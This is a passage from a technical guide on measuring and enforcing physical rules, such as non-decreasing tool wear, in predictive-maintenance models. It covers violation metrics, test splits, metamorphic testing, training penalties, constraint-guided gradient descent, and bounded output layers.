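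The rates per step and per trajectory can differ greatly. Suppose a model makes 200 step-to-step predictions for each of 100 tools and breaks the rule 100 times. The rate per step is 0.5 percent. If all the violations come from one tool with a loose sensor, the rate per trajectory is 1 percent, and a technician can fix the problem. If every tool has one violation, the rate per trajectory is 100 percent.

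Neither rate reveals a slow decline like the one described earlier, so it helps to report the largest fall below the highest prediction since the last tool change as well. Other rules can be measured by changing only $v_k$. For a mass balance it could be $|F-D-B|$, and for an upper bound, the amount by which the prediction exceeds the bound. Each rule should have its own line in the results, because kilograms and millimetres cannot be averaged together.

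### Scores that can hide violations

Researchers who build health indicators, single numbers that summarise a machine's condition, often report trendability and robustness instead. *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* measures trendability with the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and time,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a prediction's rank by size and its rank in time. A value of 1 means that the predictions always rise, and −1 that they always fall. The six wear predictions have size ranks 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 and 6, so the squared differences add up to 4 and

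$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times4}{6\times35}\approx0.89.$$

That score looks good for a model that breaks the rule at two steps out of five. On longer records, the correlation is even less sensitive to violations. Swapping each odd-numbered prediction with its successor in a steadily rising series of 100 makes predicted wear fall at 50 of the 99 steps, yet $\rho$ is still 0.9994 because no prediction is more than one place out of order.

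Robustness measures how closely the predictions follow a smoothed version of themselves. (It has nothing to do with the robustness of a temporal-logic formula in the previous section.) The same paper defines it as

$$\text{Rob}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\left|\frac{\hat y_i-\hat y_i^{s}}{\hat y_i}\right|\right),$$

where $\hat y_i^{s}$ is the smoothed value. The paper smooths with locally weighted regression, but a simpler method is enough to show how the score behaves. The table below uses the average of each prediction and its immediate neighbours.

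| Predicted wear (mm) | Falling steps | Trendability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.14, 0.12, 0.18, 0.17, 0.24 | 2 of 5 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 at every reading | 0 of 5 | Undefined | 1.00 |
| 0.1000, 0.1001, 0.1002, … 0.1005 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 | 5 of 5 | −1.00 | 0.98 |

The flat prediction gets a perfect robustness score because the formula compares the predictions only with each other, not with the tool's actual wear. Trendability detects the flat prediction, since constant values can't be ranked. But the third model gets a perfect trendability score, even though it has learned little more than to count readings and would still predict about 0.10 mm for a tool worn past its limit. Both scores need to appear beside the prediction error, and preferably beside the error near the end of the tool's life.

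Definitions also vary from paper to paper. *Domain-Adaptive Health Indicator Learning with Degradation-Stage Synchronized Sampling and Cross-Domain Autoencoder* (2026) reports a robustness score that divides the residuals by the range of the smoothed curve. With its scaling constant set to 1, the first row of the table would score 0.74 instead of 0.85. *An Unsupervised Framework for Dynamic Health Indicator Construction* (2025) uses a monotonicity score,

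$$\text{Mon}=\frac{|\text{number of rises}-\text{number of falls}|}{K-1},$$

for $K$ readings, and calculates it after smoothing. The six raw wear predictions would score 0.2. Their moving average never falls, so after smoothing they score 0.8, and both violations have disappeared. The absolute value also gives a perfect score to a model whose predicted wear falls at every step.

Which model looks best can depend on the score used. In *Constraint-Guided Learning*, a model trained to put its outputs in time order scored best on trendability, while one trained with several constraints scored best on robustness.

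### What published studies have measured

Braun and colleagues found no agreed measure of physical consistency in their 212 studies, 129 of which they discussed after reading the full texts. Researchers used the term to mean three things: obeying a fundamental law such as conservation of energy, following a known pattern of degradation such as irreversibility, or keeping the model's internal quantities within possible limits, such as a battery's charge between 0 and 1. A battery model could keep the charge within limits at every moment and still predict that an ageing cell steadily regains capacity. The reviewers consider most claims of consistency impossible to verify without a common metric. They recommend measuring how often violations occur, how large they are, and how errors accumulate over time.

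The reviewed studies consistently report better predictions than conventional models, but few show that the physics was responsible. Showing this requires an *ablation experiment*, which compares a model with an otherwise identical one that lacks only the physics. Most studies instead compared an elaborate new model with a simpler standard one, so a larger network or more careful tuning could explain the gain. In one bearing study, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues added physics through simulated data, a penalty and a separate degradation model, but did not test which of these helped. An ablation should compare violation rates as well as errors, because enforcing a rule can contribute little if the model almost never breaks it without enforcement.

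Some comparisons also unfairly favour models that include physics. The review describes a study in which Abiria and colleagues fitted the parameters of two fatigue laws to their complete dataset before dividing it into training and test data. The physical part of the model therefore contained information about the test cases that the purely data-driven models lacked. Braun and colleagues name only this case but warn that the same can happen whenever researchers estimate physical parameters from data.

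### Choosing the test data

A wear model has to work on tools it wasn't trained on, so it should be tested on whole tools kept out of the training data. *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling, based on a process-integrated single-sensor approach* warns against splitting the readings at random, because every tool wears differently. If readings 40 and 42 of one tool are in the training data and reading 41 is in the test data, the model can score well by memorizing that tool.

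The problem is worse when a program cuts a continuous signal into overlapping windows. A 100-sample window that starts 10 samples after the previous one shares 90 percent of its content with it. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows how a random split puts these near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. The paper's remedy, dividing the raw signal into separate chunks before cutting windows, removes the duplicates. However, the model is still tested on machines it was trained on unless all the chunks from each machine stay in the same set.

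*Constraint-Guided Learning* trains on six of its 17 bearings and tests on the other 11. However, it takes its validation data, which help decide when training stops, from shuffled samples of the same six training bearings. The test is still fair, but the validation results give little warning of problems on a new bearing.

A split by date is reasonable for plants that want to predict the future of machines they already own. *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2026) splits sensor data from Nokia this way, training on the earlier 85 percent and discarding any window that crosses the boundary. A good result on such a split does not show that the model will work on a newly installed machine.

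The test also has to include the conditions in which violations are likely. Braun and colleagues note that most studies claiming good generalisation tested conditions within the range of the training data and hardly ever tried truly new ones. For a wear model, the test set should include:

- the slowest and fastest cutting speeds the plant uses, and every workpiece material;
- complete tool changes, partial changes of inserts, and changes that nobody logged;
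- restarts after a pause, and at least one machine that supplied no training data.

Each condition needs its own violation rate. A model that breaks the rule on 20 percent of steel parts and no aluminium parts has an overall rate of only 2 percent if nine parts in ten are aluminium.

Information can also leak into a model through data preparation. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) lists common mistakes, such as using the whole dataset to calculate the averages for scaling, to fill in missing values or to select features. An engineer who adjusts the tolerance $\delta$ until the test tools produce no violations makes a similar mistake and learns nothing about the next tool. It is safer to divide the tools into three groups: one to train the model, one to set tolerances and thresholds, and one for a single final test.

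A subtler leak occurs when a model uses information that the plant will not have in time. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) estimates its damage thresholds from the training engines alone and smooths with past data only. But it corrects each engine's signals for operating conditions using the first fifth of that engine's life, which can't be determined until the engine has failed. The paper discloses this and proposes using a fixed number of early cycles instead, but does not recalculate its results.

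### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a model produces no violating trajectory in a test on $n$ independent tools. If its true rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

For 60 tools, $p_{\max}$ is 4.9 percent, so the test does not rule out a model that breaks the rule on about one tool in twenty.

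| Independent trajectories without a violation | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The second row matches the number of test bearings in *Constraint-Guided Learning*, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence about bearings in general. If three of 60 trajectories contained a violation, the observed rate would be 5 percent and the upper limit about 12 percent.

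Cutting the same trajectories into more windows does not add independent evidence. Imagine 20,000 windows from three machines, none with a violation. Treating the windows as independent gives an upper limit of 0.015 percent on the violation rate. But windows from one machine share its sensors, mounting and wear pattern, and a fourth machine may differ in all of them. The test therefore provides only three observations for drawing conclusions about other machines, and the limit is 63 percent. The Nokia dataset has 297,345 hourly labelled samples for the equipment that the paper calls Device A, but this count alone does not show how many separate failures the samples cover.

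The calculation also assumes that the tools tested are a random sample of those the plant will use. Results from 60 tools from one supplier are weak evidence about another supplier's tools. Dividing the 60 among four cutting speeds leaves 15 for each, and if the model breaks the rule on none of the 15 at one speed, the true rate at that speed could still be as high as 18 percent. For the rate per step, an engineer can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole tools at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time. Drawing individual steps instead would make the rate look far more precise than it is.

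### Changing an input in a known direction

Testing a rule about inputs takes pairs of inputs that the plant's log rarely contains, and *metamorphic testing* creates them. As *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the method checks relations between several runs of a program instead of comparing each output with a known correct answer, so it needs no measured wear. For the rule that more cutting force at the same feed never means less wear, the test has four steps:

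1. Take a recorded input $\mathbf x$.
2. Make a copy $\mathbf x'$ in which the force is, say, 20 N higher and everything else is the same.
3. Run the model on both.
4. Count a violation if $\hat w(\mathbf x')<\hat w(\mathbf x)-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance.

The tolerance has to suit the size of the change being tested. The faulty estimator from the first section, $\hat w=0.01\,n-0.0001\,F$, predicts 0.002 mm less wear when the force rises by 20 N. If $\epsilon$ is 0.005 mm, the estimator passes the test on every input. If the force rises by 100 N instead, the prediction falls by 0.01 mm and the estimator fails on every input.

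*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) reports the same effect in a small medical experiment. The researchers trained three models to detect heart disease and tested them on 61 patients. All three ranked patients well, scoring 0.849 to 0.900 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But when the researchers changed one input in a known direction, or swapped the patient's recorded sex, the predictions broke the expected relation in 28 to 87 percent of cases, except that one model's response to age was always correct. For logistic regression, the rate was 80 percent when cholesterol rose. The model had learned a negative coefficient for cholesterol, so its prediction moved the wrong way for every patient, and the other 20 percent passed only because the change was within the tolerance. The relations had not yet been reviewed by clinicians or tested against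 data, so some of the violations may reflect faulty relations.

The change must also leave the rule valid. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tested neural networks that predict fluid flow. They accepted a relation only if it had a physical or software basis, its preconditions held, the boundaries remained compatible after the change, and the tolerance was larger than the measuring method's own error. When they moved from slow flow around a cylinder to fast flow around a wing, they rejected the rule for incompressible flow because the air's density varied by more than a factor of two.

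One of their tests mirrors the flow and checks that the prediction is mirrored too. On the original grid, the network's typical error for one time step was about 2 percent, but its predictions for the original and mirrored flows, which should have been mirror images, differed by 74 percent. The grid's slight asymmetry could have explained part of the difference, so the team built an exactly symmetric grid, and the network failed there as well. The low average error had not revealed this fault. But the symmetric grid had no cylinder and was unlike the training data, so the test does not show how large the fault would be in normal use.

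Metamorphic tests also work on models that plan. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (Nair, Peng and Ravindran, 2026) uses a pair of original and altered problems only after a conventional solver confirms that their solutions match. One model is meant to plan the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Rotating or reflecting the map should not change the length of the trip, but it did in 12.7 percent of tests with 20 cities and 89.5 percent with 100, so testing only small problems would have made the model look much better than it was. The paper also proves that if two valid trips for the same problem differ in length, the longer one exceeds the shortest possible trip by at least that difference. Two different trips of equal length are not evidence of an error, since both may be optimal. In a factory, an engineer could apply the same idea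 by renumbering identical machines and checking that the planned completion time stays the same.

### Searching for violating inputs

Random changes may miss a violation that occurs only in a narrow range of inputs. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) describes a search for such violations. It trains a decision tree, a model made of simple if-then questions, to imitate the model under test. A solver then finds pairs of inputs for which the tree breaks the rule. The program tests each pair on the real model and reports a violation only if the real model also breaks the rule. If no pair does this, the program adds the real model's answers to the tree's training data and repeats the search.

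They trained 90 models with nine algorithms on ten public datasets covering subjects such as house prices and diabetes. They then compared their search with two methods that generate test pairs at random. Adaptive random testing spreads the pairs widely over the possible inputs, and property-based testing uses a general tool for generating random cases.

| Method | Models found to break monotonicity (of 90) | Of the 10 trained to be monotonic |
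|---|---|---|
| Solver-guided search | 68 | 2 |
| Adaptive random testing | 58 | 0 |
| Property-based testing | 42 | 0 |

The last column is the most relevant to a plant that has already tried to build a rule into its model. The algorithm used to train those ten models was supposed to guarantee monotonicity, but two of them had a few violating pairs that up to 1,000 random tests did not find. The solver-guided search, in turn, missed violations in nine models that random testing caught, all trained on two datasets where the models were inaccurate and the tree imitated them poorly. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of test. Even if neither finds a violation, only a proof over the whole range of inputs can rule one out.

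### Planting violations to test the checker

A program that counts violations can have faults too. If it misreads the tool-change column, it may treat every reading as the first of a new tool and report no violations. In a real example, Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of the blood-pressure data and retrained their models, which changed the ranking scores by at most 0.007. The violation rate for blood pressure dropped from between 31 and 67 percent to zero, but this was because a filter had rejected every negative blood pressure as impossible, leaving no cases to test. A report should therefore give the number of cases tested alongside each rate, and replace the rate with "not tested" when there were none.

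To test a checker, an engineer can plant violations in copies of trajectories known to obey the rule. Useful violations include single falls of several sizes, a slow decline, two readings in the wrong order, and a new tool with its change record deleted. The unaltered trajectories, with their correctly logged tool changes, should produce no alarms. The engineer should report the miss rate, the share of planted violations that the checker misses, and the *false alarm* rate, the share of sound readings at which it raises an alarm.

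The size of the planted falls matters a great deal. With the same 5 µm noise as in the earlier tolerance example, and true wear that hardly changes between readings, a checker that compares successive predictions would fire at the following rates:

| Planted fall (µm) | Tolerance 10 µm | Tolerance 15 µm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 24% |
| 20 | 92% | 76% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 98% |

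Both checkers catch almost all 30 µm falls, but the one with the wider tolerance misses three out of four at 10 µm. Planting only 30 µm falls would hide this weakness. The wider tolerance does reduce false alarms, to about 2 per 100 readings instead of 8. The table gives the information needed to set a threshold for live use, though how to set it is a separate problem.

A checker cannot detect some faults, however large they are. Li and colleagues planted ten faults in the software around their flow model, and their metamorphic tests caught five. All the tests missed a fault that multiplied every output by a constant, for constants from 1.1 to 4, because the predictions still had the right symmetry and the flow balance stayed within its tolerance. Similarly, a wear model that reports half the true wear would pass the monotonicity check, because halving a rising sequence leaves it rising.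 The plant needs an occasional measured value or a different kind of rule to catch that fault.

The researchers also repeated each fault 30 times, using six versions of the model and five random seeds. Five faults went undetected in all 30 trials, but their true detection rate could still be as high as 11 percent. Similarly, a checker that detects all 60 violations planted in 60 different trajectories could still have a miss rate of up to about 5 percent. That limit applies only to the kinds of fault that the testers planted.

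## Training a model to follow rules

An engineer who finds rule violations in a model's predictions can change how the model learns by imposing soft constraints. One method adds the violations to the loss that training minimises. Another leaves the loss unchanged and corrects the model's parameters whenever a prediction breaks a rule.

### Penalties

With a penalty for breaking the wear rule, the training objective, or loss, is the mean squared prediction error plus a weight $\lambda$ times the mean violation:

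$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat w_i-w_i)^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{k\in E}\max(0,\ \hat w_{k-1}-\hat w_k).$$

As before, $E$ leaves out the steps that follow a tool change. The six wear predictions from the earlier example fall twice over five steps, by 0.02 mm and 0.01 mm, so the penalty before weighting is $0.03/5=0.006$ mm.

To train a neural network, an algorithm repeatedly calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Adding a penalty to the loss for each fall in predicted wear pushes the earlier prediction down and the later one up. If predicted wear doesn't fall between two readings, the penalty adds nothing. The penalty requires each tool's readings in their original order but not measured wear, so it can also use unlabelled readings.

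The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy is traded for fewer violations. Suppose one model has a mean squared error of 100 µm² and a mean violation of 6 µm, while another has 130 µm² and 1 µm. Their losses are $100+6\lambda$ and $130+\lambda$, so the second model has the lower loss only when $\lambda$ is above 6 µm. A very large weight can ruin a model, because it can avoid all violations by predicting the same wear at every reading. The right weight also depends on the units. If an engineer converts the data from micrometres to millimetres but keeps the same number for $\lambda$, violations count a thousand times more relative to the squared error.

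The form of the penalty also matters. Scarpa and colleagues square each violation, which penalizes large falls more and small ones very little. For example, two successive measurements of the same tool might be 0.14 and 0.12 mm because of measurement error, and the model might be flexible enough to predict any two values. With the unsquared penalty, the predictions move closer together as the weight $\lambda$ grows, and they meet at 0.13 mm when $\lambda$ reaches 0.01 mm. With the squared penalty, a fall of $0.02/(1+4\lambda)$ mm remains however large $\lambda$ becomes. Scarpa and colleagues' penalty acts only during training, so it does not slow the finished model down, but the model can still break the rule in use.

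A training penalty that compares only predictions for neighbouring readings is small when the predictions decline slowly. *Physics-Informed Monotonic Conformer for Remaining Useful Life Prediction of Hydraulic Systems* instead compares pairs of samples that can be far apart in time. If predicted wear wrongly falls from 0.20 to 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16 mm, the mean violation is 0.01 mm between neighbours but 0.02 mm over all ten pairs.

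Penalties can also interfere with other terms in the loss. *Integrated physics-informed learning and resonance process signature* (2025) describes a network that predicts fatigue crack growth. Its loss has separate terms for a crack-growth law and for monotonicity. An update that improves the other terms can bring back monotonicity violations that training had removed, so the program calculates the monotonicity penalty throughout training.

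### Choosing the weight

A fixed penalty weight does not set a limit on how much a model may violate a rule. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) therefore argue in *Position* that engineers should not use fixed weights for requirements a model must meet. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent, and tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The average stayed below 70 percent with the 14 smallest weights and reached 75 percent or more with the six largest.

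They then let the weight change during training. Applied to the wear rule, their method would update it as

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\bar v-v_{\text{allowed}})\bigr),$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean violation over all steps and $\eta$ is a step size. If the plant allows 0.001 mm and the model's mean violation is 0.006 mm, the weight keeps growing until the violation comes down. In the classification test, 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried met the target. Accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 74 percent for the fixed weight that came closest. A finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

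Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods that, like the wear penalty, penalise only violations. But an engineer who uses a fixed weight for the wear penalty still has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

### Penalties based on a wear law

A penalty can also compare predictions with a physical formula. Archard's law relates the volume of worn material $V$ to the load $W$, the sliding distance $L$ and the material's hardness $H$:

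$$V=K\,\frac{WL}{H},$$

where $K$ is a wear coefficient. Since the sliding distance never decreases, neither does the wear. The law also predicts an amount, which is useful only if the formula is accurate.

*Explainable Machine Learning with Optimized Tree-Based Models and Statistical Validation* uses a simplified version of the law for steel samples. Its loss adds

$$0.1\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\hat y_i}{\max\hat y}-\frac{F_it_i}{\max(Ft)}\right)^2,$$

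where $\hat y$ is the predicted loss of mass, $F$ the load and $t$ the time. (The published formula also includes a small constant that prevents division by zero.) Hardness is missing, although the study covers both untreated steel and carburised steel, which has a hardened surface. If a training set mixes the two, the penalty pulls their predictions together for the same load and time, whereas Archard's law predicts less wear on the harder steel.

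In *A Physics-Informed Neural Network framework with strong robustness to low-accuracy physical models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that an inaccurate physical model can steer training in the wrong direction. Their method therefore weights the training according to the physical model's prediction error. Their network estimates flank wear from cutting forces during high-speed milling with boron nitride tools. The average wear error stayed below 1 µm, and the method was less sensitive to inaccurate physics than earlier weighted networks. The average error does not show how often the predicted wear decreased over time.

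Another milling study, *A novel physics-informed model for tool wear monitoring under multi-machining conditions* (2026), reports that its model's root-mean-square error was 43 percent lower and its mean percentage error 51 percent lower than those of other advanced models. The physics may explain only part of the gain, because this comparison is with different models rather than with the same model without the physics.

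### Constraint-guided gradient descent

Van Baelen and Karsmakers (2022), in *Constraint Guided Gradient Descent*, left the loss unchanged and altered the parameter update instead. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $g$ for the gradient of the ordinary loss, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\bigl(g+R\,d\,\max(\lVert g\rVert,\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

The vector $d$ points towards worse violations, so subtracting it moves the model towards obeying the rule. It has length 1 unless the model obeys every rule, in which case $d$ is zero and the update is ordinary gradient descent. The factor $R$ is greater than 1, and the original method sets it to 1.5.

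This factor ensures that the rule outweighs the loss. For example, if a model has a single parameter and $g=-4$, the loss alone would increase the parameter. If the rule requires a decrease, then $d=1$, the bracket becomes $-4+1.5\times4=2$, and the parameter decreases. A penalty that added only 1 to the gradient would give $-4+1=-3$, and the parameter would still increase. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the correction from vanishing when the ordinary gradient is close to zero.

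The method also works with rules that have no useful gradient, such as rules about rank. Suppose a model predicts remaining life as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 at three successive readings. The last two are in the wrong order, so the update raises the 0.5 and lowers the 0.6.

Van Baelen and Karsmakers proved that, with suitable step sizes and under certain conditions, the method converges to a model that obeys the rules on the training data, or to the boundary of the set of such models. One condition is that $d$ follows the shortest path from that set to the current model, and this path is hard to calculate for a large network. They also tested the method on two small datasets, each with 200 training examples. The table shows the percentage of rule checks that the predictions passed.

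| Training method | Temperature forecasts | Family spending |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 74.90% | 98.69% |
| Penalty | 99.52% | 95.87% |
| Constraint-guided | 99.96% | 99.89% |

On the spending data, the penalty led to more violations than training without rules. The constraint-guided method did best on both datasets but still broke some rules.

### A comparison on bearings

*Remaining Useful Life Prediction Using Constraint-Guided Learning with Limited Physical Knowledge* (Lemmens, Rombouts and colleagues, July 2026) compares the two methods on bearings. The team works at KU Leuven and includes both inventors of the constraint-guided method. Every model was a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards, with two layers of 128 units. The researchers calculated 32 features from the vibration signals and kept the 16 most informative. The models predicted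 remaining life on a scale from 1 to 0, so an error of 0.165 is about a sixth of the full range.

The public data came from accelerated tests in which bearings ran until they failed. The researchers trained on Bearings 1-1 and 1-2, used Bearing 1-7 for validation and tested on Bearings 1-3 and 1-4. The private data came from Flanders Make, a Belgian research centre, which had run bearings with a small dent in the outer ring until their vibration exceeded a limit. The researchers again used two bearings for training, one for validation and two for testing. These bearings had no exact record of remaining life, so the researchers used a threshold on the spikiness of the vibration to separate healthy from damaged operation. They trained each model with ten random seeds and averaged the results.

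They tested two rules separately. The monotonicity rule required predicted remaining life never to rise. The energy rule tied it to the strength of the vibration, $u$:

$$(\hat y_i-\hat y_{i+1})(u_i-u_{i+1})\le 0.$$

Predicted life must not rise when vibration grows or fall when vibration weakens. The researchers tried three penalty weights for each rule and dataset. The private data needed much larger weights. For example, the weights for the energy rule were 1, 5 and 15 on the public data and 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on the private data.

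Each cell below gives the root-mean-square error followed by the trendability, which is −1 if predicted life falls at every step.

| Training | Public 1-3 | Public 1-4 | Private, first | Private, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.165 / −0.856 | 0.226 / −0.807 | 0.156 / −0.784 | 0.135 / −0.953 |
| Monotonicity, weakest penalty | 0.182 / −0.841 | 0.215 / −0.838 | 0.138 / −0.878 | 0.107 / −0.969 |
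| Monotonicity, strongest penalty | 0.217 / −0.958 | 0.219 / −0.834 | 0.165 / −0.932 | 0.143 / −0.967 |
| Monotonicity, constraint-guided | 0.125 / −0.972 | 0.180 / −0.868 | 0.247 / −0.951 | 0.223 / −0.969 |
| Energy, middle penalty | 0.174 / −0.868 | 0.200 / −0.741 | 0.134 / −0.882 | 0.097 / −0.951 |
| Energy, constraint-guided | 0.526 / +0.467 | 0.509 / +0.377 | 0.250 / −0.870 | 0.200 / −0.964 |

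On Bearing 1-3, the strongest monotonicity penalty improved trendability but raised the error from 0.165 to 0.217. The constraint-guided method improved both, with an error of 0.125. On the first private bearing, it also improved trendability but raised the error from 0.156 to 0.247. Lemmens and colleagues attribute the difference to how the bearings wore out. Vibration on Bearing 1-3 stayed nearly constant until shortly before failure, and the constraint-guided model predicted a smooth decline from 1 to 0, which was close to the correct answer. On the private bearings, vibration rose clearly in mid-life, and predicted life fell too steeply at that stage.

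The energy rule, used as a penalty, worked best on the private bearings, where vibration rose steadily. The middle penalty weight gave the lowest error of any method on both private bearings. On the public bearings, the penalty improved accuracy only slightly, and only on Bearing 1-4, where trendability got worse. With the constraint-guided method, predicted life on the public bearings even tended to rise over time.

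The energy rule also conflicts with the earlier finding that a bearing's vibration can weaken as the damage grows. A correct prediction of remaining life breaks the rule whenever the vibration drops. If the vibration merely fluctuates for most of the bearing's life, this could happen at about half of all steps.

### What else differed between the models

The comparison does not show that the constraint-guided update was better at enforcing monotonicity than the penalty, because the constraint-guided models also received three other conditions:

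- predicted life had to stay between −0.05 and 1.05;
- it had to be at least 0.9 during the first 5 percent of each trajectory;
- it had to be at most 0.1 during the last 5 percent.

The researchers also trained these models on the rules alone, without the prediction error. This required the start and end conditions, because a model that always predicted 0.5 would satisfy monotonicity and the bounds. These conditions also contain information about the correct answer, because identifying the last 5 percent of a trajectory requires knowing when the bearing failed. On Bearing 1-3, a smooth line between the two ends was close to the truth, so the low error may result more from the start and end conditions than from monotonicity or the new update.

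The team did try including the prediction error. According to the paper, the resulting predictions were similar to those of the models without rules, accuracy never improved, and the models obeyed the rules less well. The paper includes no figures for these trials. A fairer test would give the penalty models the same bounds and end conditions, then train both kinds of model with and without the prediction error. It would also include models with the end conditions but no monotonicity rule.

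*Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models*, an earlier study from the same group, comes closer to such a test. Tefera, Van Baelen and colleagues trained networks to estimate a bearing's health on a scale from 1 to 0. One experiment replaced the constraint-guided monotonicity rule with a penalty on wrongly ordered predictions and kept the other constraints. The constraint-guided version had better trendability on 9 of the 17 bearings, but the penalty version did better on 7 of the 11 test bearings. These results give little reason to expect the constraint-guided update to produce more monotonic predictions on a new machine.

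The 2026 comparison used only two test bearings per dataset, and its ten seeds show only how much the results vary when researchers retrain the same network. Lemmens and colleagues conclude that the constraint-guided method enforces strictly decreasing predictions, but its trendability on Bearing 1-4 was −0.868. A strictly decreasing sequence would score exactly −1, so violations remained. The paper does not report their number or size.

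### Why obedience in training may not carry over

Both methods check the rule only on the training inputs. Braun and colleagues explain that changing the learning procedure steers a model towards certain solutions but does not reduce the set of functions it can represent. The trained model can therefore still break the rule on other inputs.

The simple estimator from the first section, $\hat w=0.0005F-0.6f$, shows how this can happen. Suppose the feed $f$ is constant throughout the training data and the cutting force $F$ rises at every reading. Predicted wear then never falls, and the penalty is zero. If the next tool meets a softer patch of metal and the force drops by 20 N, predicted wear falls by 0.01 mm, which training never penalised because the data contained no such drop.

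Tefera and colleagues' results show how large the gap can be. The table gives trendability for the seven bearings in their first operating condition; the ideal value is again −1. In this study, the energy rule limited how far health could fall between two readings, based on how much the vibration energy had changed.

| Bearing | Used for | All constraints | Without the energy rule | Ranking penalty only |
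|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | Training | −0.991 | −0.985 | −0.998 |
| 1-2 | Training | −0.963 | −0.876 | −0.989 |
| 1-3 | Testing | −0.392 | −0.775 | −0.418 |
| 1-4 | Testing | −0.785 | −0.710 | −0.921 |
| 1-5 | Testing | +0.316 | −0.237 | −0.537 |
| 1-6 | Testing | +0.157 | −0.433 | −0.500 |
| 1-7 | Testing | +0.339 | −0.658 | −0.868 |

With all the constraints, the model looked almost perfectly monotonic on the training bearings, but on three of the five test bearings its health estimates tended to rise as the bearing wore out. Removing the energy rule reversed that tendency on all three. Removing it also made trendability slightly worse on the training bearings, so an engineer looking only at the training results would have had no reason to suspect the rule. The gap between training and test results also appeared in a second public dataset, where trendability ranged from −0.838 to −0.937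 on the training bearings and from −0.417 to +0.184 on the test bearings.

More varied training data, including records of tools whose wear nobody measured, can narrow the gap. *Constraint Guided Autoencoders for Joint Optimization of Condition Indicator Estimation* (Meire, 2025) added a monotonicity rule to a bearing model that could also learn from unlabelled data, and the model's output became more monotonic on two datasets. But even a large training set cannot include every input the model will receive.

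### Monotonic predictions with the wrong shape

Even a model that obeys the monotonicity rule on new data can get the shape of the wear curve wrong, like the battery model described earlier. In the table below, the tool wears quickly at first, then slowly, then quickly again as it approaches the 0.30 mm limit. Neither model's predictions ever fall, so the penalty is zero for both.

| Reading | Actual wear (mm) | Model A (mm) | Model B (mm) |
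|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Model A misses the rapid wear at the end, so a plant relying on it would leave a worn-out tool in the machine. With Model B, the plant would discard the tool at reading 3, when it had reached less than half its permitted wear. Model B's start and end values are correct, so conditions like those in the bearing comparison would not detect its error. The steep mid-life fall in predicted life on the private bearings was a similar error.

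An engineer could add a limit on how fast wear may rise. A limit of 0.08 mm per reading would reject Model B, whose predictions rise by 0.15 and 0.10 mm in the first two steps. It would also reject the tool's actual wear, which rises by 0.10 mm in the last step, when the plant most needs a correct prediction.

Monotonic predictions can also have the wrong scale. *Multi-Physics Monotone Score Transport for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* points out that monotonic methods do not by themselves keep a wear model calibrated when cutting conditions change. If a harder workpiece raises every cutting force by 20 percent, a model that relies on force may overestimate wear throughout the tool's life, even though its estimates still rise in the correct order.

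## Models and output layers that enforce a rule exactly

An engineer can guarantee a rule for inputs absent from the training data only by building it into the model's structure or correcting each prediction afterwards. Fitting the brushing polynomial under an expert's rules did this for a simple kind of model, but neural networks need other methods.

### Bounded outputs

The easiest rule to build in is a bound. The network's last step passes the raw output $z$ through a function that cannot leave the permitted range, such as

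$$\hat y=a+\frac{b-a}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which always lies between $a$ and $b$. With the brushing expert's limits of 0.1 and 0.5 µm, a raw output of 0 gives a roughness of 0.30 µm, and a raw output of 4 gives 0.493 µm. If the only bound is zero from below, the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is enough. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Entropy Prediction in Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) uses softplus to keep a predicted rate of entropy production positive for every input and every setting of the network's parameters, so even a badly trained network obeys the rule.

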